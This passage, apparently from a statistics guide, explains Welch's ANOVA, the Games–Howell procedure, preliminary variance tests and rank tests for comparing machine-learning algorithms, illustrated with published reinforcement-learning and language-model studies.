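Charles Dunnett's T3 procedure, from 1980, is a close alternative. It uses the same standard errors and degrees of freedom but takes its critical value from the studentized maximum modulus, the distribution of the largest absolute value among several t-statistics. Its intervals are slightly wider (for B minus A, the interval would be about 2.7 to 7.3), but it controls false positives more strictly in small groups, where the family-wise error rate of the Games–Howell procedure can rise a little above 5 per cent.

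Chen and colleagues use the two tests to narrow a search for useful molecules. A language model first sorts the candidates into five clusters by their predicted score on a chemical property, from extremely low to extremely high. The search program then measures molecules one at a time. Welch's ANOVA tests whether the cluster means differ at all, and the Games–Howell procedure compares every pair. When two clusters differ significantly, the program drops the one with the lower mean.

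The groups in this application are very small at first, because each search starts with ten measured molecules spread evenly over the clusters, about two in each. A variance calculated from two values is almost worthless. Later molecules are not a random sample, because the program picks the ones that look promising. The p-values are therefore only rough guides. That may be good enough for a search, where a false positive leads to a neglected cluster rather than a false claim in print. Across six data sets, Chen and colleagues found that excluding clusters cut prediction time by 10 to 25 per cent. Search results stayed stable with a threshold of 0.01 and became modestly worse with 0.05.

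### Testing variance and means in 14,400 training runs

Hollenstein, Auddy and colleagues (2022), in *Action Noise in Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, applied Levene's test and the Games–Howell procedure to the same runs to find out whether a training method improved consistency as well as average performance. Action noise is a random disturbance that a training program adds to an agent's actions so that the agent tries actions it would not otherwise take. Most programs keep the noise at a constant strength throughout training. Hollenstein and colleagues compared this with two schedules that reduce the noise to zero, one linearly and one along an S-shaped (logistic) curve.

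They trained four algorithms on six simulated control tasks, with five noise strengths, two noise types and the three schedules, for a total of 720 configurations. They ran each configuration with 20 seeds, and the resulting 14,400 runs took about six weeks on their computing cluster. Every run had its own randomly drawn seed, so the groups were independent. The score of a run was its overall performance, based on 100 evaluations.

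The two types of noise were Gaussian, where each disturbance is independent of the last, and Ornstein–Uhlenbeck, where successive disturbances resemble each other. The researchers compared them with Welch's t-test, which is equivalent to Welch's ANOVA with two groups. Neither type was significantly better over all six tasks. Ornstein–Uhlenbeck noise was better on Hopper, where a one-legged robot learns to hop, and on Mountain-Car, where a weak car must rock back and forth to gain enough speed to climb a hill. Gaussian noise was better on Reacher, a robot-arm task.

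In the comparison of schedules, each task had three groups of 800 runs, one per schedule (4 algorithms × 5 strengths × 2 types × 20 seeds). The raw scores within a group vary widely for reasons unrelated to the schedule. On Hopper with constant noise, for example, the average over 20 seeds ranged from 222 to 2,044 across configurations. Hollenstein and colleagues therefore standardised the scores, rescaling them to a common mean and spread within each combination of algorithm, noise strength and noise type. A standardised score shows how well a run did compared with runs that had the same settings but possibly a different schedule.

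They then used Levene's test, in its median version, to compare the variances of the schedules, and the Games–Howell procedure to compare the means.

| Task | Lower variance than constant noise | Higher mean than constant noise | Lower mean than constant noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | linear, logistic | linear, logistic | |
| Hopper | linear, logistic | linear, logistic | |
| Walker2D | linear, logistic | linear, logistic | |
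| Reacher | linear, logistic | linear | |
| Mountain-Car | | logistic | linear |
| Inverted-Pendulum-Swingup | | | logistic |

Each schedule reduced the variance on four of the six tasks and raised the mean on four. Constant noise never had a significantly lower variance than either schedule. On Reacher, the logistic schedule reduced the variance without raising the mean, an effect that a test of means alone would have missed. On Mountain-Car, it raised the mean, but its variance was not significantly lower than that of constant noise.

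The reduction in variance is harder to interpret than it looks, because each group of 800 mixes 40 configurations. Its variance has two parts:

$$\text{variance of the group} = \text{average variance between seeds} + \text{variance between configurations} .$$

Standardising removes the differences that all three schedules share, but a schedule may help some configurations and harm others, which adds to the second part. On Walker2D, for example, SAC with weak Gaussian noise averaged 1,413 under constant noise and 1,235 under the linear schedule, but with the strongest noise it averaged 367 under constant noise and 491 under the linear schedule. Lower variance in the whole group could therefore mean that runs with different seeds became more alike, that the choice of noise strength mattered less, or both. Hollenstein and colleagues mention both benefits, but Levene's test on the combined groups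 cannot distinguish between them. A test of run-to-run variance would compare the schedules within each configuration, using the 20 seeds of each.

The mixture is less of a problem when comparing means. Differences between configurations inflate the standard error, so the Games–Howell procedure is, if anything, too conservative about the average effect over these particular configurations.

With 800 runs in a group, even very small effects become statistically significant. On Half-Cheetah, both schedules beat constant noise with p below one in a million, yet in a separate ANOVA the choice of schedule accounted for only 0.7 per cent of the variation in scores. The most it accounted for on any task was 4.8 per cent, on Reacher. The strength of the noise mattered far more, accounting for 66 per cent of the variation on Hopper.

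### A stricter threshold and a misprinted formula

Hollenstein and colleagues required p < 0.01 for a difference in means instead of the usual 0.05. They cite simulations from 2011 in which unequal variances and non-normal scores together produced too many false positives, and a threshold of 0.38 × 0.05 = 0.019 brought the false positive rate back to the intended 5 per cent. They also cite simulations from 1973 in support of 0.01, but these are weaker evidence because they predate the Games–Howell procedure and concern the studentized range more generally.

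The stricter threshold did not change any of the positive findings about schedules, since every significant difference in means had p < 0.0001. It might matter in a study with six runs per algorithm, where p-values between 0.01 and 0.05 are common.

Readers who want to copy the method should not copy the formula for the degrees of freedom in its appendix. The appendix gives

$$\frac{\left(\dfrac{s_i^2}{n_i} + \dfrac{s_j^2}{n_j}\right)^2}{\left(\dfrac{s_i^2}{n_i}\right)^2 + \left(\dfrac{s_j^2}{n_j}\right)^2} ,$$

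without the divisors $n_i - 1$ and $n_j - 1$. This version always lies between 1 and 2, however many runs there are. For two groups of 800 with equal variances, the correct value is 1,598 and the misprinted formula gives 2.

The published p-values cannot have come from this version. With 2 degrees of freedom, a p-value of one in a million requires a t of about 1,000. The standard error of a difference between two groups of 800 standardised scores is about 0.05, so the means would have to be about 50 standard deviations apart. The software probably used the correct formula, and the mistake was only in the write-up.

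The misprinted formula would give intervals that are much too wide. In the worked example, the interval for B minus A would be 0.2 to 9.8 instead of 2.8 to 7.2. For the pairs with C, the critical value would be so large that no plausible difference could reach it.

### Few runs per group

Hollenstein and colleagues advise at least six runs per group for the Games–Howell procedure. The worked example only just meets this minimum. With fewer runs, the critical value rises steeply, particularly if one algorithm accounts for most of the variance. For three algorithms, the difference between two means must exceed the following number of standard errors.

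| Runs per group | Equal variances | One variance much larger |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.56 | 5.89 |
| 5 | 2.86 | 3.56 |
| 6 | 2.74 | 3.25 |
| 10 | 2.55 | 2.79 |
| 20 | 2.44 | 2.54 |

Sample variances are also less reliable in small groups, and this affects the weights in Welch's ANOVA. Three runs that happen to score close together may look like a very precise result. With three normally distributed scores, one sample variance in forty is less than a fortieth of the true value, which makes that group's weight at least forty times too large. Welch's correction allows for this on average, but it is an approximation that works best when the groups are not tiny.

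### Skewed scores

Skewed scores cause a related problem, because a sample that lacks the rare extreme values has both the wrong mean and too small a variance. Suppose an algorithm scores about 90 when training succeeds, with the same small variance as B, but fails and scores 0 in one run out of six on average. Its true mean is 75, which is 10 points below B's 85. But in a third of six-run experiments, no run would fail. The algorithm would then appear to average about 90 with hardly any spread, and the Games–Howell procedure would almost always find it significantly better than B.

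This error is possible because each group's variance is estimated separately. If an algorithm that sometimes fails happens to succeed in all six runs, its scores look exactly like those of a reliable algorithm. With 20 runs, the chance of seeing no failure falls to under 3 per cent. If one of the six runs does fail and scores 0, the standard error is 15 points, and no realistic difference is significant.

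*The Latent Bridge* (Li and Shi, 2026) reports a milder case. Its game-playing agents pair a fast model, which chooses each action, with a slower one that plans. The study compares passing the plan to the fast model as text with passing it as numbers fed directly into the model. In the maze game MsPacman, the numerical channel averaged 628 points (standard deviation 356) and the text channel averaged 408 (standard deviation 92). Welch's t-test gave p = 0.06. Because the numerical channel's scores fell into two clusters, Li and Shi preferred the Mann–Whitney test, which compares ranks and gave p = 0.01. Rank tests address a somewhat different hypothesis, and unequal variances affect them too.

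### Groups with no variance

Every run of an algorithm can get the same score, for example when all runs solve a task completely, when all runs fail, or when the score has only a few possible values. The weight $n_i/s_i^2$ then requires division by zero, and software typically returns an error or an undefined result.

If only one group, A, has zero variance, $F$ still has a finite limit. As A's variance shrinks towards zero, the weighted mean moves to A's mean, and for the late scores $F$ approaches 35.4 with 6.7 degrees of freedom. The Games–Howell procedure also still works, because the variance of the other group in each pair keeps the standard error above zero. Both calculations treat A's mean as known exactly, which six identical scores do not justify. If two groups have zero variance and different means, both $F$ and the $t$ for that pair are infinite. Adding a tiny amount to each variance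 removes the error message, but the p-value then depends on the amount added.

Li and Shi faced this often, because their agents usually took whichever action the model rated highest, and many games then unfolded identically every time. They state a rule for comparing two groups:

- If both groups vary and look roughly normal, use Welch's t-test.
- If only one group varies, use the Mann–Whitney test.
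- If neither group varies, report the two scores but claim no p-value.

The third part is sound, because two constants give no information about how much either score might have varied. The paper applies the rule less strictly in its own table. In the arcade game Q*bert, the text channel scored 125 in all twelve episodes and the numerical channel scored 50 in all twelve. The table gives p < 0.001 for this comparison, with a note that the value is mechanical and not a statement about sampling.

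The caution was right, because the apparent certainty had come from the way the agents chose actions. When they instead chose at random in proportion to the model's ratings, scores in Q*bert began to vary. With the best degree of randomness for each channel, text averaged 185 and numbers averaged 146 (p = 0.50). In another game, Seaquest, the numerical channel had scored exactly 80 every time and beaten the text channel's average of 63 (p < 0.001). With random choices, the numerical channel averaged 125 and the text channel averaged 143 (p = 0.15).

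The twelve observations in each group were also evaluation episodes (four from each of three evaluation seeds), not separate training runs. A standard deviation of zero therefore showed only that one trained system behaved the same way in every episode.

When a group of training runs has no variance, it usually means that the measure is too coarse or the task too easy. If every run of two algorithms succeeds in every test episode, a harder task or a finer score, such as the time taken to succeed, will reveal more than any adjustment to the statistical test. If one algorithm always scores 100 and another ranges from 40 to 95, a plot of the individual scores is enough to show the difference.

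### Log scaling before the test

Researchers sometimes take logarithms of the scores before comparing means. This makes sense when ratios matter more than differences, as with running times, where going from 1 second to 2 is as much of a slowdown as going from 10 to 20. Logarithms also equalise the variances if each group's standard deviation is proportional to its mean.

Peng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Correct Fixes Run Alike*, combined log scaling with Welch's ANOVA. They asked four language models to repair bugs in real software and compared the speed of the repairs that passed the tests, including the original developer's repair. 262 of the bugs had at least two different correct repairs. They measured each repair five times, each time in a fresh process that ran the relevant test many times, and recorded the running time and processor instruction count.

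Welch's ANOVA on the logarithms showed a significant difference in instruction counts for 110 of the 262 bugs (42 per cent) and in running time for 91 (35 per cent). If no repairs had differed in speed, a threshold of 0.05 would have produced about 13 significant results, so most of these differences are probably real. Five measurements per repair is rather few for Welch's test, but the team reserved processor cores for the measurements to reduce noise.

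The earlier practice was to look only at the relative standard deviation of the repairs' average speeds, which ignores how much repeated measurements of one repair vary. This criterion and Welch's ANOVA sometimes disagreed. For one bug, the relative standard deviation was only 0.075 per cent, but Welch's ANOVA gave p = 0.002. The five repairs for that bug used two strategies. All six pairs of repairs with different strategies differed at the 0.05 level, while none of the four pairs with the same strategy did. Peng and colleagues computed these ten p-values pair by pair, without the correction for the number of pairs that the Games–Howell procedure would have made. Even if real, a difference of that size would rarely matter to anyone running the software.

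The logarithm itself makes almost no difference for such close results. It is very nearly linear over a range of less than 1 per cent, and a linear rescaling of all the scores leaves $F$ unchanged. In half of the 262 cases, the relative standard deviation in instruction counts was 0.21 per cent or less. Log scaling matters for the few cases where one repair took several times as long as another.

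Log scaling would not make the pooled analysis suitable for the late scores either. C's mean is only 12 per cent higher than A's, but its standard deviation is ten times as large, so the standard deviation is far from proportional to the mean. Taking logarithms reduces the ratio of C's variance to A's only from 101 to about 82.

Taking logarithms also changes the null hypothesis, especially when variances differ. The mean of the logarithms corresponds to the geometric mean of the scores, which is lower than the ordinary mean by an amount that grows with the spread. C's late scores have an ordinary mean of 90 and a geometric mean of 89.05, while A's two means are both 80 to one decimal place. If two algorithms have the same average logarithm and the scores are log-normal, the more variable one has the higher average score. A developer who cares about total reward should therefore test the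 original scores. In many reinforcement-learning tasks, taking logarithms isn't possible because rewards can be zero or negative.

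## Should a variance test choose the test of means?

Many statistics textbooks tell researchers to test for equal variances first and let the result choose the test of means. With three or more algorithms, the rule is:

1. Run Levene's test on the scores.
2. If p is 0.05 or higher, use ANOVA and Tukey's HSD.
3. If p is below 0.05, use Welch's ANOVA and the Games–Howell procedure.

Statisticians call this a conditional procedure. In the worked example, it leads to Tukey's HSD for the overall scores (p = 0.91) and Games–Howell for the late scores (p = 0.0036). Using Games–Howell for both measures would give the same significant pairs. The rule therefore makes no difference in this example, but it matters when the evidence about the variances is less clear.

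In *A note on preliminary tests of equality of variances*, Zimmerman (2004) wrote that statisticians no longer widely recommended preliminary variance tests, although some textbooks and software packages still included them. Some still do, such as *AgroDesign* (2026), a Python package for agricultural experiments that treats conclusions as statistically valid when tests of normality and equal variances do not reject those assumptions. A small experiment can meet this standard more easily than a large one because its tests have less chance of detecting a violation.

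### Three studies in software engineering

*A Comparison of Reinforcement Learning Frameworks for Software Testing Tasks* (Nouwou Mindom, Nikanjam and Khomh, 2022) compares reinforcement-learning agents from three software libraries. One task was to find bugs planted in a maze game, with ten runs per agent. The paper uses Welch's ANOVA and Games–Howell throughout because Welch's test does not assume equal variances, and its account of the analysis mentions no variance test.

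Their p-values have a different problem, which choosing another ANOVA would not fix. Two agents had average rewards of −0.30 and −0.32, and a random score from the first would beat one from the second only 52 per cent of the time, yet the reported p-value is zero. Ten scores per group could not produce that p-value from such a small difference. It would take thousands, so the analysis must have counted many measurements from each run as separate observations.

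The following year, the same three researchers used Tukey's test by default, and Welch's ANOVA with Games–Howell "when the variances in our results are not equal" (Nouwou Mindom, Nikanjam and Khomh, 2023, *Harnessing Pre-trained Generalist Agents for Software Engineering Tasks*). They did not name a test for deciding whether the variances were equal.

The omission matters in one of their comparisons. In the maze game, the published mean and standard deviation imply that a specialist agent found 4, 4, 4, 4 and 3 bugs in its five runs. Three versions of a pretrained agent found 8 bugs in every run. The median version of Levene's test gives F(3, 16) = 1.00 and p = 0.42 for these counts, which leads to Tukey's HSD. The mean version gives F(3, 16) = 7.11 and p = 0.003, which leads to Games–Howell.

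The published p-value for the specialist against each pretrained version is about $10^{-14}$, which is consistent with Tukey's HSD. Games–Howell would give about $10^{-4}$. The pooled variance is only 0.05, a quarter of the specialist's own variance, because the other three groups did not vary. Those three groups were probably the same agent, since the comparison came before the fine-tuning that would have made them different. A gap of 4.2 bugs is significant under both tests, but a smaller gap might not have been.

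Durán, Martinez and colleagues (2024), in *Insights into resource utilization of code small language models serving*, added a normality test to the rule. They measured the energy, time and computing resources that twelve code-writing models used under different software configurations, repeating the experiment ten times. They checked normality with the Shapiro–Wilk test and equal variances with Levene's test. They used Welch's ANOVA and Games–Howell for energy, running time, processor use and memory use, because these data passed the normality check but had unequal variances. Three measures of graphics-processor use failed the normality check, so they analysed those with the Kruskal–Wallis and Dunn tests, which compare ranks.

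### The argument for testing first

Pooled tests have more power when variances are equal, and Levene's test can detect unequal variances. The argument for the conditional procedure is that researchers should therefore use Levene's test to find out when pooling is safe.

Pooled tests have more power, but the gain is small. Delacre, Lakens and Leys (2017) concluded that Welch's t-test loses little power compared with the ordinary t-test when the assumptions hold, and recommended it as the default. With two groups of equal size, the two tests have the same $t$ and differ only in their degrees of freedom. The loss is somewhat larger with three groups, A, B and C, because Tukey's HSD also uses C's runs to estimate the variance when it compares A with B, while Games–Howell does not.

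The power lost by using Games–Howell instead of Tukey's HSD can be estimated from the critical values. Suppose three algorithms have normal scores with equal variances, and Tukey's HSD has 80 per cent power to detect a particular difference between two of them. Games–Howell would have about 78 per cent power with ten runs per algorithm, about 75 per cent with six, and less than 70 per cent with three.

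Levene's test usually fails to detect even a tenfold difference in variance with five runs per group. Minitab, a statistical software company, gives this low power as a reason not to run a variance test before a two-sample t-test. Older variance tests are more powerful but too sensitive to non-normal scores.

Judging sample variances by eye can also mislead. Zimmerman and Zumbo (2009), in *Hazards in Choosing Between Pooled and Separate-Variances t Tests*, simulated groups of 8 and 12 scores in which one true standard deviation was 1.5 times the other. The ratio of the sample standard deviations averaged 1.56 but had a standard deviation of 0.58. With normal scores, about a fifth of such samples would have a ratio below 1.1 and appear to have equal variances. The sample ratio became a reliable guide only with much larger groups.

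### The false-positive rate of both steps together

A researcher who follows the rule runs two tests, and the false-positive rate that matters is that of the whole procedure. Say that a data set passes if Levene's test does not reject equal variances, and fails if it does. When the true means are equal, the false-positive rate is

$$\alpha_{\text{rule}} = P(\text{pass})\,P(\text{pooled test rejects}\mid\text{pass}) + P(\text{fail})\,P(\text{Welch's test rejects}\mid\text{fail}).$$

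Each test of means may have a 5 per cent false-positive rate over all data sets. The formula, however, uses each test's rate among only the data sets for which Levene's test selects it, and that rate can be quite different.

Using Levene's test to choose the test of means causes little trouble when the true variances are equal and the scores are normal. Levene's test then depends only on the relative scatter of runs around their own group centres, which is independent of the group means and the pooled variance. Passing it therefore does not change the probability that ANOVA rejects, so ANOVA's false-positive rate among passing data sets is still exactly 5 per cent. Only about one data set in twenty fails, so the overall false-positive rate stays close to 5 per cent.

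Unequal variances can change the pooled t-test's false-positive rate, especially when the groups also differ in size. Zimmerman and Zumbo examined groups of 10 and 60 scores in which the smaller group's standard deviation was 1.6 times the larger group's. The pooled t-test had a false-positive rate of about 15 per cent, while Welch's test stayed close to 5 per cent.

A rough calculation gives the rate for the conditional procedure. Levene's test would pass a little over half of these data sets, mostly those in which the small group happened to vary less than usual. The standard error is then too small even by the pooled test's own standards, so the pooled test rejects in about 17 per cent of them. In the data sets that fail, the small group usually varied more than expected. Welch's test then has a large standard error and rejects in only about 2 per cent. The total is

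$$0.55 \times 0.17 + 0.45 \times 0.02 \approx 0.10 .$$

Welch's test has a false positive rate of 5 per cent on average, rejecting slightly too often when sample variances are low and too rarely when they are high. The conditional procedure uses Welch's test mainly when it rejects too rarely, and uses the pooled test, which makes the stronger assumption of equal variances, for most of the other data sets. Its false positive rate is therefore 10 per cent, which is lower than the 15 per cent from always pooling but still twice the intended rate. Using Welch's test every time would keep the rate at 5 per cent.

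### Evidence from simulations

Zimmerman simulated this two-step rule with a preliminary Levene's test on two groups of different sizes. The rule did not hold the false-positive rate at the intended level and usually made the error worse. The rate changed more when samples were smaller, when the variances differed slightly rather than greatly, and when the significance threshold was stricter. Slight differences cause problems because Levene's test usually misses them. Zimmerman also found that Welch's test became less valid when used only after a significant variance test, and recommended always using it when group sizes differ.

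Hayes and Cai (2007), in *Further evaluating the conditional decision rule for comparing two independent means*, checked whether the conditional rule would work well with a better variance test or non-normal data. They tried four variance tests on samples from 49 distributions that varied in skew and tail weight. Several unconditional tests, including Welch's, controlled false positives at least as well as the conditional rule. The rule did not fail everywhere, but a more complicated procedure needs some advantage to justify it, and Hayes and Cai found none in its false-positive rate.

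Running both t-tests and reporting whichever is significant is a worse practice. Zimmerman and Zumbo measured its effect by simulating 50,000 pairs of samples for each case. The table gives approximate false-positive rates at the 0.05 threshold.

| More variable group | Other group | Ratio of standard deviations | Ratio of variances | Pooled test | Welch's test | Either test significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
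| 10 scores | 60 scores | 1.1 | 1.21 | 7% | 5% | 8% |
| 10 scores | 60 scores | 1.6 | 2.56 | 15% | 5% | 15% |
| 60 scores | 10 scores | 1.1 | 1.21 | 3.5% | 5% | 6% |

When the smaller group had 1.8 times the standard deviation of the larger, the pooled test's rejection rate reached almost 19 per cent. When the larger group was more variable, the pooled test rejected too rarely, so it would miss real differences.

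These simulations concern two groups. For three or more, *Taking Parametric Assumptions Seriously* (Delacre, Leys and colleagues, 2019) similarly argues that researchers should use Welch's ANOVA instead of the classical F-test. The formula for the rule's false-positive rate applies to any number of groups, but the size of the error depends on the number of groups, their sizes and which of them vary most.

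### Equal numbers of runs and crashed runs

Defenders of pooled tests can fairly reply that most machine-learning studies give every algorithm the same number of runs. Markowski and Markowski (1990), in *Conditions for the Effectiveness of a Preliminary Test of Variance*, found that the ordinary t-test was insensitive to unequal variances when the groups were normal and equal in size, so no preliminary test was necessary. When group sizes differed, the preliminary F-test often failed to detect the differences in variance that made the t-test unreliable.

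Equal group sizes protect the t-test because the pooled and separate standard errors are then identical:

$$\sqrt{\frac{s_1^2+s_2^2}{2}\left(\frac{1}{n}+\frac{1}{n}\right)} = \sqrt{\frac{s_1^2}{n}+\frac{s_2^2}{n}} .$$

With three groups, the pooled variance also includes the third group, so this equality no longer holds for each pair. The omnibus F-test still has some protection against unequal variances. For three normal groups of six runs each, one with four times the variance of the others, its false-positive rate is about 7 per cent. If one algorithm accounts for nearly all the variation, the rate approaches 11 per cent. That is undesirable, but unequal group sizes can cause much larger errors.

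Equal group sizes limit the rate of false positives in the omnibus test, but they do not give every pair the right standard error. In the worked example, all three algorithms have six late scores, and C's variance still hides the clear difference between A and B.

Crashed runs can remove even this limited protection. Suppose A, B and C have ten runs each and the same true mean, and only C varies noticeably. Tukey's HSD would report a false difference in about 7 per cent of experiments. If five of C's runs crashed for reasons unrelated to their scores and the researcher left them out, the rate would rise to about 26 per cent, because a pooled test does worst when the group with the greatest variance has the fewest runs.

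Crashes may also be related to performance. If C's worst late run, with a score of 70, had crashed and left no score, C's mean would rise from 90 to 94 and its variance would fall from 201.6 to 132. The p-value of Levene's test would rise from 0.0036 to 0.009. The remaining runs would make C look better and more consistent than it is. Welch's ANOVA allows for the smaller group but cannot recover the missing low score.

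### Skewed scores and normality tests

Skew can cause trouble whichever test the rule selects. Suppose two groups of $n$ runs have distributions of the same shape, with skewness $\gamma$ (a measure of asymmetry) and standard deviations $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$. The skewness of the difference between their means is

$$\frac{\gamma}{\sqrt{n}}\;\frac{\sigma_1^3-\sigma_2^3}{(\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2)^{3/2}} .$$

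If the standard deviations are equal, the numerator is zero and the skew cancels. If $\sigma_1$ is three times $\sigma_2$, most of the skew remains. At that ratio, with six runs per algorithm drawn from exponential distributions, which have a skewness of 2, the difference in means has a skewness of about 0.67. Welch's test estimates the standard error separately for each group, but it takes its critical values from a symmetric distribution.

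Skew also makes a group's sample mean and variance depend on each other. A preliminary variance test then selects samples partly by their means, which it should not do.

Adding a normality test, as Durán and colleagues did, brings similar problems. With few runs, the test can easily miss serious skew because rare failures may not occur in the sample.

The normality test will also reject some normal groups by chance. With three normal groups tested separately at the 0.05 level, it will reject at least one in about 14 per cent of experiments, and the researcher would then switch to a rank test unnecessarily.

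*Probability Models in Statistical Data Analysis* (2020) discusses this wider debate over checking assumptions before choosing a test. It cites Fay and Proschan's advice against using a normality test to choose between a t-test and the rank-based Wilcoxon–Mann–Whitney test. It reports mixed results for such combined procedures, depending on which tests are combined, but notes that surprisingly many researchers advise against them.

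### When a preliminary check can help

*Probability Models in Statistical Data Analysis* also cites a 2019 theoretical result by Shamsudheen and Hennig that is more favourable to preliminary checks. They considered a researcher who meets some data sets that satisfy an assumption and others that violate it. If one test works clearly better when the assumption holds and another when it is violated, a check that usually tells the two cases apart can give better results overall than always using either test.

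By this reasoning, testing variances before comparing means can add little power. When variances are equal, correctly choosing Tukey's HSD over Games–Howell would raise power by about 5 percentage points with six runs per algorithm and about 2 points with ten. Levene's test distinguishes equal from unequal variances best when there are many runs, but the choice then makes almost no difference to power. The gain is larger with very few runs, but that is where Levene's test is least reliable.

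A better check might still be possible if it were designed for the particular method that follows it, as *Probability Models in Statistical Data Analysis* suggests. For a pooled test, the check would assess whether the variances differ enough to distort the result, given the group sizes. Even a large difference may do little harm when two groups are the same size, but with groups of 10 and 60, a standard deviation only 10 per cent higher in the smaller group raises the false-positive rate to 7 per cent. Levene's test at a fixed threshold of 0.05 does not distinguish harmful differences from harmless ones.

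A stricter rule would allow pooling only if an equivalence test showed that the variances were similar enough. But six runs per algorithm are far too few to show this, so the rule would nearly always lead to Welch's ANOVA.

### Choosing a policy

Testing variances first does little harm when they are equal and preserves most of the pooled tests' small advantage in power. When they are unequal, the false-positive rate depends on variances that the researcher does not know. The conclusion can also depend on a minor detail of the variance test.

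*Preliminary Testing* gives an example with two groups of twelve quiz scores. Levene's test around the mean, as in SPSS, gives p = 0.030 and leads to Welch's t-test, which gives p = 0.051. The median version, as in Minitab, gives p = 0.071 and leads to the ordinary t-test, which gives p = 0.046. Two researchers applying the same rule to the same data would therefore disagree about whether the groups differ, because their software uses different versions of Levene's test.

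Always using Welch's ANOVA and Games–Howell removes this source of disagreement. It loses a few points of power if the variances are equal, and the intervals are usually slightly wider. *Always use Welch's t-test instead of Student's t-test* argues that researchers can rarely be sure that variances are equal without a very powerful test or a convincing reason to think the groups could not differ in spread. Its claim that the two t-tests return the same p-value whenever variances are equal is too strong. Sample variances usually differ even when the true variances are equal, so the p-values usually differ slightly too.

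Welch's tests are also less dependable in very small groups. Adusah and Brooks cite a simulation by Zimmerman, with groups of 5 and 25 and equal variances, in which Welch's t-test had a false-positive rate of 5.8 per cent instead of 5. This error is small, but Welch's ANOVA also has unstable weights when groups have only three to five runs. Pooling gives a more stable estimate of variance, but that estimate can be consistently wrong. With three runs for each of three algorithms, the ordinary F-test's false-positive rate approaches 15 per cent if one algorithm accounts for nearly all the variation.

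A researcher can instead choose the test from prior knowledge, before seeing the scores. Earlier studies of the same algorithms on the same task, with many runs each, might show that their variances are similar. Pooling the variances would then be reasonable, particularly if the new study has only a few runs. This policy avoids a preliminary test on the new data, but its false-positive rate depends on how accurate the prior knowledge is. The researcher should record the reason for the choice, so that readers can see that the results did not influence it.

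A small pilot study is not enough to choose between the tests of means. Using separate seeds makes the variance test independent of the final comparison but no more powerful. In the example with groups of 10 and 60, a pilot of the same size would still lead to the pooled test about 55 per cent of the time. The false-positive rate would be $0.55 \times 0.15 + 0.45 \times 0.05 \approx 0.105$, about the same as when one data set is used for both the variance test and the comparison. Most of the excess false positives in this case come from choosing the wrong test rather than from using the data twice.

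Machine learning researchers can probably rarely know in advance that variances are equal, because changes to an algorithm often affect its consistency. Hollenstein and colleagues, for example, found that each of their noise schedules lowered the variance of scores on four of six tasks. With at least six runs per algorithm and roughly normal scores, Welch's ANOVA and Games–Howell are therefore the better default. Researchers can still run Levene's test to check whether the algorithms differ in consistency, but its result should not decide how they compare the means.

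## Rank, permutation and bootstrap comparisons

Researchers often switch to a non-parametric test when Levene's test rejects equal variances. Non-parametric tests do not assume that scores are normal, but the common rank tests compute p-values by assuming that all groups have the same distribution, and therefore the same variance. *Statistics decrypted*, a review of statistical practice, therefore advises against the rank-based Kruskal–Wallis test when unequal variances rule out ANOVA, and recommends Welch's ANOVA instead. A better reason to use a rank test is to compare something other than the groups' means.

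### What rank tests compare

The Mann–Whitney test, also known as the Wilcoxon rank-sum test, compares every run of one algorithm with every run of another. It concerns the stochastic superiority of Y over X,

$$\theta = P(X < Y) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(X = Y),$$

which is the probability that a random run of Y beats a random run of X, with ties counting half. If $\theta = 1/2$, neither algorithm tends to beat the other. The share of pairs that Y wins estimates $\theta$.

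Among the late scores, C beats B in 24 of the 36 pairs of runs, so the estimate is 0.67. C's four best runs beat every run of B, and its two worst lose to all of them. B beats A in all 36 pairs. C beats A in 26 pairs and ties in two. Counting each tie as half a win gives 27/36 = 0.75.

The Kruskal–Wallis test extends the comparison to three or more groups. The researcher ranks all $N$ runs together, giving tied runs their average rank, and calculates

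$$H = \frac{12}{N(N+1)}\sum_i n_i\left(\bar{R}_i - \frac{N+1}{2}\right)^2,$$

where $\bar{R}_i$ is the mean rank of group $i$. For the late scores, the mean ranks are 5 for A, 11.5 for B and 12 for C, against an overall mean of 9.5. After a small correction for ties, $H = 6.45$. The chi-squared approximation with two degrees of freedom gives $p = e^{-H/2} = 0.040$.

C's mean is 5 points above B's, with an interval from −13.8 to 23.8. C also beat B in two thirds of their pairs (24 of 36), which is useful to a developer who will train one model and wants the better of the two. But ranks don't reflect the size of each win or loss. If C's worst run had scored 0 instead of 70, every rank would have stayed the same, even though C's mean would have dropped to 78.3, below both A's and B's.

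Mann–Whitney is a test of medians, as many textbooks describe it, only if the two distributions have the same shape and spread, so that one is a shifted copy of the other. Oku (2026), in *Revisiting the Brunner-Munzel test from the viewpoint of local linear approximation*, constructs two distributions with the same median where values from one tend to be larger than values from the other. *Analyzing lognormal data* notes that two log-normal distributions with different medians have different shapes even when their logarithms have the same standard deviation, so the condition rarely holds for such data.

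Stochastic superiority also does not always rank three algorithms. In an example from Oku, group A scores 1, 6 and 8, group B scores 2, 4 and 9, and group C scores 3, 5 and 7. All three means are 5, but B beats A, C beats B, and A beats C, each in five of nine pairs.

### Dunn's test for pairs

A significant Kruskal–Wallis result does not identify which groups differ. Researchers usually follow it with Dunn's test, which *Behavioral Augmentation of UML Class Diagrams* (2025) uses to compare language models. For groups $i$ and $j$, the statistic is

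$$Z_{ij} = \frac{\bar{R}_i - \bar{R}_j}{\sqrt{\dfrac{N(N+1)}{12}\left(\dfrac{1}{n_i}+\dfrac{1}{n_j}\right)}} .$$

That study then applies the Holm correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of comparisons, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. *Computational Intelligence based Land-use Allocation Approaches for Mixed Use Areas* (2025) compares planning algorithms similarly but uses the Bonferroni correction. Its null hypothesis for the Kruskal–Wallis test is that the performance distributions are equal, so rejecting it does not by itself show that the algorithms' means or medians differ.

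On the late scores, Dunn's test gives p = 0.035 for A against B, 0.023 for A against C and 0.87 for B against C. The Holm correction raises the first two to about 0.07, so no pair is significant, even though every run of B beat every run of A. The uncorrected p-value is also slightly smaller for A against C than for A against B, even though the scores of A and C overlap.

This happens because Dunn's test uses ranks from all 18 runs. C's runs lie at both ends of the ranking, and the standard error reflects the spread of all 18 ranks, much as the pooled variance includes C's variance when A is compared with B. Separate Mann–Whitney tests rank only the two groups being compared. They give exact p-values of 0.002 for A against B, 0.18 for A against C and 0.37 for B against C. After the Holm correction, only A and B differ significantly, the same result as with Games–Howell.

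### Brunner–Munzel and unequal spread

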